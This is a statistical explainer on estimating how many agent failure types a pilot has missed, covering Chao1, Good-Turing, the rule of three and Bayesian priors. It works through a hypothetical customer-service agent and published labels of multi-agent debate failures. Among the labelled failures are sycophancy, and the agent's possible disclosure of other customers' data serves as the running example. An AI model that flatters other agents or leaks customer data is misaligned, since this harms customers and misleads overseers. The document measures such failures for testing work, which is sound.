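f0 × e^(−m × 2 × f2 / (n × f1))

Here f0 is the Chao1 estimate of unseen types, 2.7 for the company. To find a share g of the estimated total, the team sets this expression equal to (1 − g) × total and solves for m:

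m = (n × f1) / (2 × f2) × ln(f0 / ((1 − g) × total))

Detecting 95% of the company's estimated 14.7 types would take m = 267 × ln(2.67/0.73), or about 340 more runs, and detecting 90% would take about 160. The formula gives no finite answer for 100%, so Chao and colleagues instead calculate when the expected number of singletons falls below one half, which takes about 860 more runs. Across seven published surveys, they found that the median additional effort needed was 2.2 times the original effort to detect every estimated species and 0.8 times to detect 90%.

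The 340 depends heavily on the estimate of 2.7. With the corrected 1.5 unseen types, the same reasoning gives only about 120 more runs.

The larger problem is that 95% of the estimated total can be much less than 95% of the true total. Chao and colleagues treated a British collection of 15,609 moths and butterflies as the whole population, so they knew it had 240 species. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size, applied the formula, and then simulated the extra sampling it called for. The table gives the averages.

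| Individuals sampled | Species seen | Chao1 total | Extra individuals for 95% of that total | Species found after the extra sampling | Share of the true 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 119 | 166 | 1,415 | 161 | 67% |
| 1,500 | 148 | 188 | 2,098 | 181 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 175 | 209 | 3,166 | 199 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 214 | 233 | 3,681 | 221 | 92% |

The extra sampling always reached at least about 95% of the estimated total, as the formula predicted. But that estimate was too low at each of these sample sizes, and it rose as the sample grew. A team that finishes its 340 extra runs should therefore expect to need more when it repeats the calculation.

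### Predicting new types in the next runs

A team can estimate how many new failure types will appear in the next m runs, rather than the total number of types. Later data can check this estimate, and extremely rare types hardly affect it.

In the 1940s, Corbet put it to the statistician R. A. Fisher, asking how many new species he would catch in two more years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. Good and G. H. Toulmin published a simple solution in 1956, which Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) explain in *Estimating the number of unseen species*. Let t be the number of further runs divided by the number already done. A type is absent from the pilot with probability e^(−λ) and appears in the further runs with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The second factor equals the series tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …, and multiplying each term by e^(−λ) and adding over all types turns it into one of the expected counts:

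expected new types = t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − t⁴ × f4 + …

For Corbet's second two years, t is 1 and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … gives 75 new species. Chao's planning formula gives 67 for the same data. The two methods roughly agree here, but for the company's pilot they agree only for short extrapolations.

| Further runs | Good-Toulmin | Chao's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
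| 200 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 800 | −15,948 | 2.5 |

For 400 further runs, the Good-Toulmin sum adds 1 for every type that appeared an odd number of times in the pilot and subtracts 1 for every type that appeared an even number of times. The most common type appeared 14 times, so it subtracts 1. If it had appeared 15 times, the sum would be 2 instead of 0. These contributions from common types cancel over many pilots, so the sum is right on average, but in a single pilot with 12 types they leave a standard error of up to √12, or about 3.5. The estimates of 0 and 2.1 are therefore consistent. Chao's formula avoids this noise by leaving out the common types, but it will usually be too low when predicting far beyond the pilot because it assumes that all unseen types are equally frequent.

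When t is greater than 1, the powers of t grow so fast that the common types dominate the sum. At 800 further runs (t = 2), the type seen 14 times contributes −2¹⁴, or −16,384.

#### Smoothing

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted reduced this problem in 1976 by giving later terms of the sum less and less weight. Orlitsky and colleagues showed why this weighting works. If the sum is cut off after a fixed number of terms, the estimate tends to alternate between too high and too low as the cut-off moves. Efron and Thisted's weights amount to cutting off at a random point and averaging, so these errors largely cancel. Orlitsky and colleagues also found better weights and proved that such estimates can work for up to about ln(n) times the original sample of n runs. No method can go substantially further without assumptions about how often each failure type occurs.

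For a pilot of 400 runs, ln(n) is about 6, which suggests that the estimate can extend to about 2,400 further runs. A production month of 50,000 runs is 125 times the pilot and far out of range. Even 2,400 is optimistic for a pilot, because the proof measures error relative to the extreme case in which every further run shows a new failure type. At 800 further runs, the proof's upper bound on the error is on the order of 180 types.

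Applying the improved weights to the company's pilot, with the recommended first four counts (f1 to f4), gives an estimate of 0.75 new types in the next 800 runs. Using three counts gives 2.0, and using five gives −1.0. Smoothing removes the absurd −15,948, but 12 types are too few for a forecast over twice as many runs as the pilot.

### Tests on language-model outputs

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used the smoothed estimator to estimate how many theorems and diseases language models can name but have not yet named. Their method, KnowSum, prompts a model for 20 theorems at a time, up to 30,000 times, merges different names for the same theorem, and counts how often each appears. To test the method, they hid between half and three quarters of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions closely matched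 the actual counts, even when the hidden part was three times the size of the visible part.

The headline totals, however, extrapolate to 100 times the sample. GPT-4o named 702 theorems and has an estimated total of 1,189, while GPT-3.5 Turbo named 868 and has an estimated total of 1,064. This reversal of the ranking depends on extrapolating farther than the tests covered and well beyond ln(n), which is only about 13 even with 600,000 answers.

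The researchers chose t = 100 because the estimates stopped rising at around 80 times the sample. The formula itself makes them level off, because the weight on each singleton approaches the number of counts used as t grows. The estimate therefore flattens even if a model has an endless supply of rare theorems. With ten counts and t = 100, each singleton adds 9.47 unseen items to the estimate. In one question-answering test, Mistral 7B produced 630 biomedical keywords, and KnowSum estimated 5,966 more, or 9.47 times as many. The formula gives exactly this ratio when every keyword appeared exactly once, whatever the true total is. A pilot in which nearly every failure type is a singleton would have the same problem.

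*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) deals with small samples. In its worked example, a language model answered one question 15 times and gave six different answers, three of them once and two twice. The researchers assumed that 21 other answers existed, each with a probability of 1%, so the next five attempts should show 1.03 new answers on average. They report estimates of 1.0 from Good-Toulmin, 2.25 from Chao1, 5.8 from ACE and 1.02 from their own method, which adjusts the Good-Toulmin figure when singletons (answers seen only once) make up much of the sample.

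Chao1 and ACE estimate the total number of unseen answers, which was 21. Chao1's estimate was about a ninth of that and ACE's about a quarter, so both were too low, although the paper concludes that they overshoot. The Good-Toulmin figure of 1.0 is also only the first term of the sum. All the terms together give 0.78, and with that value the new method would give about 0.80 instead of 1.02.

Vipulanandan and colleagues also ran 360 experiments on artificial data, Shakespeare's works and a large collection of words from Google. Their method was more stable than older methods when singletons (types seen only once) dominated, but its estimates of the number of new types differed little from those of Good-Toulmin and the smoothed version. In the tests on real text, the predictions extended only 3% to 10% beyond the sample, equivalent to 12 to 40 more runs after a pilot of 400.

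Software testers face the same question in estimating how many branches of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues applied the ecologists' estimators to this problem in 2023. The estimates are hard to check because no general procedure can compute the true number for an arbitrary program. Adaptive bias also distorts them.

### Using the estimate

Most of the errors in these tests were underestimates. Chao1 was too low for the moths, the trees and the 15 answers, and *Completing Linnaeus's inventory of the Swedish insect fauna* notes that most such estimators tend to be too low when samples are small. A high estimate is therefore evidence that a review is unfinished. A pilot with 20 singletons and five doubletons would have an estimated 40 unseen types, so its team could hardly claim that its list was nearly complete.

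The company's estimate of 2.7 unseen types has a standard error of about 3, so it is compatible with there being none. The singletons are stronger evidence of unseen types. If pilots like this one averaged fewer than about 1.37 singletons, four or more would appear less than 5% of the time. The average missing mass after such a pilot is therefore probably at least 1.37/400, or 0.34%, which is about 170 runs a month with a failure type not on the list.

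A low estimate does not show that the list is complete. Chao and colleagues suggest that sampling can stop once every species seen so far has appeared at least twice, because the estimated number of unseen species is then zero. But 400 runs of the earlier agent, with ten failure types at 0.05% each, could easily meet that condition with all ten still unseen.

Like the missing mass, the estimate does not measure severity. The company can use it to decide how much time to reserve for diagnosing new types after release. It should also record which codebook it used, since a different one could have changed the estimate from 0.1 to 4.9.

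## Checking the methods on 3,211 labelled agent failures

These estimates can be checked on a large collection of labelled failures, but not on the company's pilot, because nobody knows the true frequencies of the pilot's failure types. The check treats the whole collection as production, so its label counts are the true frequencies, and treats smaller random samples from it as pilots.

Few published collections of failures allow this check. According to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), lists of language-model errors usually give only the final number of categories, such as 15 to 20 from about 300,000 errors in mathematics. The paper proposes drawing repeated subsamples of the failures and plotting the number of categories found at each sample size. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes such a curve and the number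 of runs behind every label.

### The collection

Pitre and colleagues studied debates in which several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for up to five rounds. The questions came from eight public test sets in areas such as finance, medicine, ethics and coding. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and they kept the 3,211 that lasted more than one round.

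Language models did most of the labelling. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarised each failed run and proposed three to eight short tags, with evidence from the run for each. After software merged near-duplicates, models sorted the tags into six broad categories and 26 fine labels, and the researchers tidied some labels by hand. A run can have several fine labels, with an average of 4.2.

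Three people then examined each of 200 randomly chosen failed runs. They first described in their own words what had gone wrong, without seeing the labels, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of the fine labels. The automatic labels also agreed fairly well with the labels people assigned (F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

The 26 fine labels apply to 1,993, 1,913, 1,379, 834, 790, 764, 739, 715, 631, 567, 537, 494, 393, 351, 300, 249, 186, 156, 149, 114, 98, 55, 29, 14, 5 and 1 failed runs. The most common is "persistent wrong framing after correction", where the models keep a mistaken reading of the question after a better one has appeared. The rarest is sycophancy, where a model agrees with another instead of judging for itself.

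### Predicting the discovery curve

"Poor information sharing", where one model holds a relevant fact and does not pass it on clearly, affects 29 of the 3,211 failed runs, or 0.90%. The detection formula gives the chance that 50 failed runs include at least one example:

1 − (1 − 29/3,211)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.635 = 36%

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh draw from an endless supply. Pitre and colleagues drew their samples from a fixed collection, and a sample of 2,000 uses up most of it. That matters most for the rarest labels. A sample of 2,000 has a 62% chance (2,000/3,211) of including the only run with sycophancy, whereas the formula gives 46%. For a label found in K runs, the exact chance of missing it in a sample of n is:

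C(3,211 − K, n) / C(3,211, n)

The table uses this version throughout. At 50 runs the correction changes almost nothing.

| Label | Failed runs with it | Chance in 50 | Chance in 200 | Chance in 500 | Chance in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 1,913 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Edge-case handling failure | 249 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
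| False equivalence between answers | 55 | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Poor information sharing | 29 | 37% | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Tool output misread | 14 | 20% | 59% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Refusal to revise | 5 | 8% | 28% | 57% | 99% |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 2% | 6% | 16% | 62% |

Adding up the chances that each of the 26 labels appears in a sample gives the number of different labels the sample should contain on average. Pitre and colleagues measured the same quantity by drawing ten random samples of each size.

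| Failed runs read | Labels found, predicted | Labels found, measured | Share predicted | Share measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 23.7 | 23.9 | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 94.7% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The measured average differs most from the expected value at 50 runs, by 0.6 labels. This is not surprising, because the average of ten samples of that size typically misses the expected value by about 0.35. At 2,000 runs, the number of labels found depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes the sycophancy run. The measured average of 25.8 suggests that about eight of the ten samples included it, when six would be typical.

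The five labels that Pitre and colleagues name as the slowest to appear are also the five rarest. By the same calculation, they account for 86% of the labels that a sample of 50 would miss. All six broad categories appeared within 50 runs, as the formula predicts, because even the smallest covers 14% of the failed runs.

Using one average frequency for every label would have given a very different prediction. The average label affects 16% of failed runs, and at that rate 50 runs would almost always include all 26 labels. In practice they included 21.

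Having several labels per run also speeds up discovery. Fifty failed runs averaging 4.2 labels each contain about 210 sightings. With only one label per run and the same relative frequencies, 50 runs would have found about 16 of the 26 labels. The company's pilot has 46 failed runs with one label each, so if its failure types are as uneven in frequency as these, its list is probably less complete than the 81% in the first row.

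This agreement checks the arithmetic under ideal conditions. Random draws from a collection are representative of it by construction, but real pilots may not be. Pitre and colleagues reused fixed samples of 100 questions per test set across different arrangements of models, so the 7,300 runs probably cover only about 800 distinct questions. A team would not get this curve if its first 50 failures came from a handful of those questions, or if it tested only some kinds of task. Edge-case failures appeared in 27.9% of the failed runs on one coding test set but in 3.0% of those on the other test sets. Without that coding test set, 50 failed runs would have a 78% chance of including at least one edge-case failure, compared with 98% for the whole collection.

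### Applying Good-Turing and Chao2

Good-Turing and Chao2 use the numbers of labels seen in exactly one run (Q1) and exactly two runs (Q2), so they do not need the true frequencies. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) calculates the expected number of types seen exactly k times by adding up each type's binomial probability of being seen k times.

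The table does this for the 26 labels, with an adjustment for drawing from a fixed collection. The results come from applying formulas to expected counts, not from a simulation, so they show a typical sample but not how much samples vary.

| Failed runs read | Labels found | Expected Q1 | Expected Q2 | New labels per 100 further runs, Good-Turing | New labels per 100 further runs, true | Total labels, Chao2 |
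|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 23.0 |
| 200 | 23.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 24.6 |
| 500 | 24.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 25.3 |

The Good-Turing estimate is almost exactly right at every size, as the leave-one-out argument predicts.

A sample of 50 runs would miss 4.4 of the 26 labels on average, or 17%. But the next run would have an average of 4.2 labels, of which only 0.045 would be new. The labels already found would therefore account for about 99% of those in the next run.

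Chao2 underestimates the true total of 26 labels at every sample size. After 50 runs, it adds 1.4 unseen labels to the 21.6 found, about a third of the 4.4 still missing. It assumes the missing labels are as frequent as a typical label seen once, here 3.3%, but their actual average is 1.0%. The shortfall shrinks as the sample grows only because fewer labels remain unseen.

Estimates from a single sample can be much less accurate than these averages. If the labels occur independently, about 7% of samples of 50 contain no label seen exactly once. For those samples, Good-Turing and Chao2 would both give estimates of zero, although about four labels would be missing. Chao2's average over many real samples would also differ somewhat from the table, because the method divides one small count by another.

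### From failed runs to all runs

These frequencies are shares of failed runs, so multiplying them by the failure rate gives the frequency p used elsewhere. In the debates, the 3,211 failed runs are 44% of the 7,300, so poor information sharing affects 0.90% × 44%, or 0.40%, of all runs. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 331 failed runs, or 753 runs in total.

Most customer-service agents fail less often than that, so collecting the same number of failures takes longer. At the company's failure rate of 11.5%, a failure type that makes up 0.90% of failures affects about 1 run in 960, and a pilot would need about 2,900 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The rows of the discovery curve change in the same way:

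| Failed runs read | Total runs at a 44% failure rate | Total runs at an 11.5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 114 | 435 |
| 200 | 455 | 1,739 |
| 500 | 1,137 | 4,348 |
| 2,000 | 4,547 | 17,391 |

Multiplying by the failure rate counts only runs that ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended correctly and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Premature consensus, where the models agree too early without checking, appeared in 20% of the correct debates and 71% of a comparable set of failed ones. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a different prompt to label the correct debates. A team that wants to know how often its agent skips a check across all runs needs to grade the successful ones too.

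The frequencies will not apply to a company's agent, because most of the common labels describe how a group of models reaches agreement, which has no equivalent in a single agent talking to a customer. Pitre and colleagues say that their collection does not fully cover agents that rely heavily on tools, files or memory, which may fail in other ways, such as in planning or keeping track of earlier steps. A company can reuse the method on its own failures, but 200 of them may not reveal 92% of its failure types.

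### Failure types that the list leaves out

The 26 labels are only the ones that the researchers' procedure found and kept, so the end of the discovery curve looks more reassuring than it is. The curve gains 2.9 labels between 50 and 200 failed runs but only 1.0 between 500 and 2,000, also a fourfold increase in runs. *The Architecture of Errors* assumes that the number of categories grows with the logarithm of the number of failures, which would add the same number for each fourfold increase. The flattening could be evidence against that assumption, but any curve drawn from a finished list reaches 100% of that list at the full collection, however many types the list omits.

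The two estimates for the whole collection look just as reassuring. Sycophancy is the only label that appeared in exactly one run, so the Good-Turing estimate is 1/3,211, or 0.03 new labels per 100 further failed runs. No label appeared in exactly two runs, so Chao2 needs its corrected form, which estimates zero unseen labels.

That result depends on a step in the labelling. The researchers had a model combine the labels proposed for similar tags and instructed it not to "preserve tiny one-off labels". Sycophancy survived, perhaps because it was already on the list from an earlier step. If the model had discarded 20 labels that appeared in one run each, the true number of such labels would be 21, including sycophancy. The Good-Turing estimate would then be 0.65 new labels per 100 failed runs instead of 0.03, and Chao2 would give 210 unseen labels instead of none. The published counts don't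 show how many labels the model dropped.

The human check suggests that some failure types are missing from the labels. People described errors without seeing the labels, and 6.6% of those errors fitted none of the fine labels. If they described at least one error in each of the 200 runs, at least 13 errors fitted none. The Good-Turing estimate, however, gives only a 6% chance of any new label in another 200 failed runs. Some of the unmatched errors may be vague descriptions rather than new types, but probably not all.

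Microbiologists have met the same problem. They identify species by their DNA, and common sequence-processing software deletes any sequence that appears only once (a singleton), because many of these are reading errors. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, argue that Chao1 and ACE are meaningless on data with the singletons removed. But if the singletons are kept, the errors inflate the estimates. Deng and colleagues suggest grouping sequences into broader units, so that a small reading error no longer creates a new species. The equivalent for a pilot is a somewhat coarser codebook, fixed in advance, that still keeps every failure type seen only once.

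Chiu and Chao try to recover the singletons from the higher counts. They apply the inequality behind Chao1 one step further along, which gives a lower bound on the number of singletons:

f1 ≥ about 2 × f2² / (3 × f3)

Here f3 is the number of types seen exactly three times. In the debate collection, no label appeared two, three or four times, so the method can't produce an estimate. In the company's pilot, f2 is 3 and f3 is 1, which gives an estimate of 6 singletons, while the grader counted 4. If one more type had been seen three times, the estimate would have been 3. The method is too unstable for a dozen types, though it suits DNA samples, which contain thousands.

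The human check also provides little evidence about the rare labels on the list. A random sample of 200 of the 3,211 failed runs would contain about 1.2 sightings of the three rarest labels combined, so the overall agreement score of 0.84 comes almost entirely from the common ones. The researchers also checked whether each category covers at least 5% of the runs, which counts against rare labels. Nine of the 26 fine labels fall below that threshold. These choices are reasonable for a list meant to describe the main ways that debates fail, but not for estimating unseen types.

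### A collection in which most categories are rare

Real coding sessions gave far fewer examples of each type of failure. Li and colleagues used 5,001 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. Language models judged which sessions had failed and described each failure, and the researchers automatically grouped similar descriptions into 538 categories. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, so the average category has fewer than two, compared with an average of more than 500 sightings per label in the debate collection.

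The researchers treated 4,961 of the sessions as the whole population and drew from it at random, so they knew the true missing mass at every step. It started at about 15%, the overall failure rate, because every failure is new at first. After 3,000 draws it had fallen only to below 10%. Some of that fall came from drawing the same sessions again. If every failed session had been its own category, repeated draws alone would have lowered the missing mass to about 8%. With fresh sessions, new categories would presumably have kept appearing at a higher rate.

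Li and colleagues also built an upper bound on the missing mass that stays valid however often a team checks it, so the team does not have to fix its checkpoints in advance. The method resembles a series of bets that the missing mass is below some level. The bettor gains money on each run without a new failure type and loses money on each run with one, and the team can rule out higher levels once the winnings are large enough. In the coding data, the bound took 3,045 sessions on average to fall below 10%. When people checked only some of a language model's pass-or-fail judgements, they had to grade only 896 sessions, but reaching the same bound took 8,943 sessions in total.

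Part of the difference between the two collections comes from the work, since coding projects vary more than test questions. Much of it probably comes from how the failures were grouped, since one procedure discarded one-off labels and the other kept 538 small clusters. A team can judge whether its own list of failure types will keep growing from the share of types that appeared only once. In the company's pilot that share is 4 out of 12, so its list is likely to keep growing for some time after release.

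## What a pilot with no observed failures allows a team to conclude

The agent never disclosed another customer's data in the company's 400 runs. Good-Turing and Chao1 describe all unseen failure types as a group, so they provide little information about this one. The rule of three gives an upper limit on its frequency from the number of runs alone.

### The rule of three

The 95% upper bound is the frequency p at which the chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

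(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p for small p, this comes to about 3/n, just as a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 3/p runs. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to a wide medical audience in 1983, in an article titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

For 400 runs, both the exact formula and the rule give 0.75%. The pilot is therefore compatible with up to about 370 disclosures in a month of 50,000 runs. A higher confidence level replaces the 0.05 with a smaller number, which raises the constant.

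| Bound | Rule | After 400 clean runs | In 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, one-sided | 3.0/n | 0.75% | 373 |
| 95%, two-sided | 3.7/n | 0.92% | 459 |
| 99%, one-sided | 4.6/n | 1.14% | 572 |

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end. With no failures, the lower end is always zero, so a one-sided bound suits this case better, but much statistical software reports the two-sided interval by default.

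The rule of three overstates the bound in very small pilots. After 20 clean runs it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only above 30 runs. Browne's letter in *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more runs. The letter misprints the exact formula, with 0.95 in place of 0.05, which would give 0.013% for 400 runs, nearly 60 times too low.

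#### Correcting for the grader and for repeated tasks

The team divides the bound by the grader's sensitivity and, when runs are correlated, replaces n with the effective sample size. The table applies both corrections, using the 133 effective runs from the earlier pilot variant that runs each of 80 tasks five times.

| Assumption | 95% upper bound | In 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, perfect grader | 0.75% | 373 |
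| Grader recognises 80% | 0.93% | 466 |
| Effective sample of 133 runs | 2.2% | 1,111 |
| Both | 2.8% | 1,389 |

The effective sample size is only an approximation here, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own failure rate, is more exact. With the same correlation of 0.5, it gives 1.6% instead of 2.2%.

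The rule of three also applies to the grader. If the grader flags all 50 disclosures that the team planted in a test, it could still miss up to about 6% of similar ones.

### What the bound covers

If none of the 400 runs had failed in any way, the 0.75% upper bound would have applied to the combined frequency of all failure types, including types nobody had named. The team would not need a codebook, because it would only be counting whether each run failed. The grader would still have to recognise unfamiliar failures.

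The company's pilot had 46 failed runs, so the rule covers only a failure type, or group of types, that the company singled out before it looked at the results. If the company had listed data disclosures, payments to strangers and deleted accounts as its critical failures, and none had occurred, the upper bound on their combined rate would be 0.75%.

The company cannot define the group after the pilot as "everything that did not happen". That group has no failures in any pilot, however many types are missing, so a count of zero provides no information. Applying the rule of three to it would give an upper bound of 0.75% on the missing mass, but the Good-Turing estimate is 1.0%, with an upper bound of 2.3%. Dropping a type from the list because it occurred is the same mistake. If "refund issued to the wrong account" was on the critical list, the list has one failure in 400 runs and an upper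 bound of about 1.2%.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the pilot. Kaur compared two standard collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a collection resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because the queries were ordinary traffic, the comparison does not show how closely the collections resemble real attacks. Without reason to believe that test and production requests are alike, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in production.

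A clean result can also come from a test too small to be informative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, recommends classifying the result for each part of a system as a finding, no finding, or uninformative. The team should set the boundary between the last two before it extracts the data. In a pilot of agents that configure computer networks, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, saw no damage to other customers' services in sets of 20, 6 and 4 runs per type of interface. Six clean runs are compatible with damage in 39% of runs, and four with damage in 53%. The researchers used the rule of three to set their run budget and describe the study as a pilot with small counts. They attribute the absence of damage to the isolation between customers on the network, which gives a reason to expect few failures that the counts alone do not.

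### The Bayesian reading

To calculate the probability that the true failure frequency is below 0.75%, a team needs a prior, which describes how plausible each frequency was before the pilot. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each frequency p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A uniform prior treats every failure frequency from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Under this prior, after n runs with no failures, there is a 95% probability that the frequency is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is about 3/(n + 1). For 400 runs this is 0.74%, almost the same as the 0.75% from the rule of three. Cook (2010) notes in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that a person who accepts this prior can say the frequency is probably below 3/n.

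The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to failure frequencies near 0% and 100%. After 400 runs with no failures, its 95% upper limit is 0.48%.

Either prior also gives the chance of a failure in future runs. With the uniform prior, the density after the pilot is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next m runs are also clean is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over that density, which comes to (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Therefore:

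chance of at least one failure in the next m runs = m / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half.

| After 400 clean runs | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 95% limit on the frequency | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| Average frequency | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| Chance of a disclosure in the next 400 runs | 50% | 29% |
| Chance of a disclosure in the next 5,000 runs | 93% | 73% |
| Chance of a disclosure in the next 50,000 runs | 99% | 91% |

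Some users of the rule have also taken 3 as the most failures to expect in a second sample of the same size. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) reject this in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, because 3 is a limit on the average number of failures, and the actual number varies around that average. With the uniform prior, the chance of more than three disclosures in the next 400 runs is 6%, so the 95% limit for those runs is four.

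### The dispute over priors

The gap between 0.74% and 0.48% is awkward because the uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to represent ignorance. Jovanovic and Levy proposed the uniform prior in 1997 as the most conservative of a family of priors under which lower frequencies are at least as plausible as higher ones. Their general version of the rule is 3/(n + b), where b is 1 for the uniform prior and larger if the team has earlier evidence, which counts as b − 1 additional clean runs. If the company were willing to count 200 clean runs of a closely related agent, b would be 201 and the limit would be 3/601, or 0.5%.

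Statisticians who prefer informative priors object that nobody believes the uniform prior, because it implies a 50% chance, before the pilot, that the agent discloses data in more than half of its conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast medium for X-rays. An older medium caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new one caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. The paper instead uses a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average falls to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%.

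Those low figures come mostly from the shape of the prior. The curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to their two assumptions puts half of its probability on reaction rates below about 1 in 700 million. Few doctors would have thought such low rates that likely before the trial. The two assumptions sound moderate, but they don't determine how the probability is spread among very low rates, and a sample with no reactions can't correct that spread.

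Similar reasoning favours the uniform prior over the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys density is infinite at zero, so it reinforces a zero result. Before any runs, it gives a 2% chance that the failure frequency is below 1 in 1,000, while the uniform prior gives 0.1%. Tuyl and his co-authors compared the candidates for this situation in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), and their 2009 paper supports the uniform prior. It is one of only two common default priors that agree with the rule of three.

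#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers in software reliability, among them Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and Xingyu Zhao, developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. An engineer can rarely defend a whole prior curve but may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "given how we built this software, I am 90% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs". The method uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the most pessimistic answer.

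Let θ be the confidence that p is at most some low value e. To find the chance that p is above a limit b after n clean runs, the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at e and the remaining 1 − θ just above b. This makes the low frequencies as hard as possible to tell from the high ones. The result is:

chance that p exceeds b = (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ / [(1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ + θ(1 − e)ⁿ]

Setting this to 5% gives the limit. For e = 0.01% and 400 clean runs:

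| Confidence before the pilot that p is at most 0.01% | 95% limit after the pilot |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 0.74% |
| 90% | 0.20% |

The method removes the arbitrary shape of the prior, but a team still needs a basis for choosing θ. In conventional safety engineering, that basis can be records of similar software built the same way. A team with a new language-model agent usually has no such records, and with θ at 50% the method does no better than the rule of three.

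The company should use the rule of three or the uniform prior in statements to customers or regulators, who have no reason to share its optimism. It can use an informed prior for its own decisions if it also shows how the answer changes under a less favourable prior.

### Using a bound as an estimate

An upper bound on a failure rate is cautious only if overestimating the rate is the safer error in the calculation that uses it. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. About 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative before her, and from that the rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. With a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000, that rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having it. The researchers' own average estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%,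 so using the upper bound made the disorder look less likely.

Adding bounds causes a different error, which is to overstate the total risk. Accounting for risk often means adding up several rare failures, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when a team combines figures from the rule of three. Suppose the company tests three kinds of failure in three separate pilots of 400 runs and sees none. Adding the bounds gives 2.2%. But the chance that all three pilots are clean depends on the sum of the three frequencies and falls to 5% when that sum reaches 0.75%, so the correct bound on the total is a third of the 2.2% figure.

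Comparing one agent's observed failure rate with another's upper bound is also unsafe. Suppose the old agent disclosed data in 3 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 0 of 400. Comparing the old agent's observed rate of 0.3% with the new agent's upper bound of 0.75% makes the new agent look worse, although its record is better. The company should compare the two bounds or the two estimates.

### Retesting after a fix

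Teams often use the rule as a pass mark. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, a team might require 300 runs without a failure. If the agent fails, the team changes something and repeats the test on new requests.

Suppose the change does nothing and the true failure rate is still 1%. The agent passes all 300 runs of the retest with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If the developers make five useless changes and test after each, they have a 22% chance of at least one clean test. On paper, a clean test after several attempts looks just as good as one passed on the first attempt.

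As with repeated checks of the missing mass, a team can correct for repeated attempts by setting their number in advance and dividing the 5% error allowance among them. With five attempts, each has a 1% allowance and requires 459 clean runs instead of 299. A team that starts again without a limit on attempts should report all the earlier ones.

Retests are weaker evidence still for rare failures. The company saw "refund issued to the wrong account" once in 400 runs. If its true frequency is 0.25%, an agent whose fix did nothing has a 37% chance of completing another 400 runs without repeating it. If half of the developers' fixes work completely and half do nothing, there is still a 27% chance after a clean retest that this fix did nothing.

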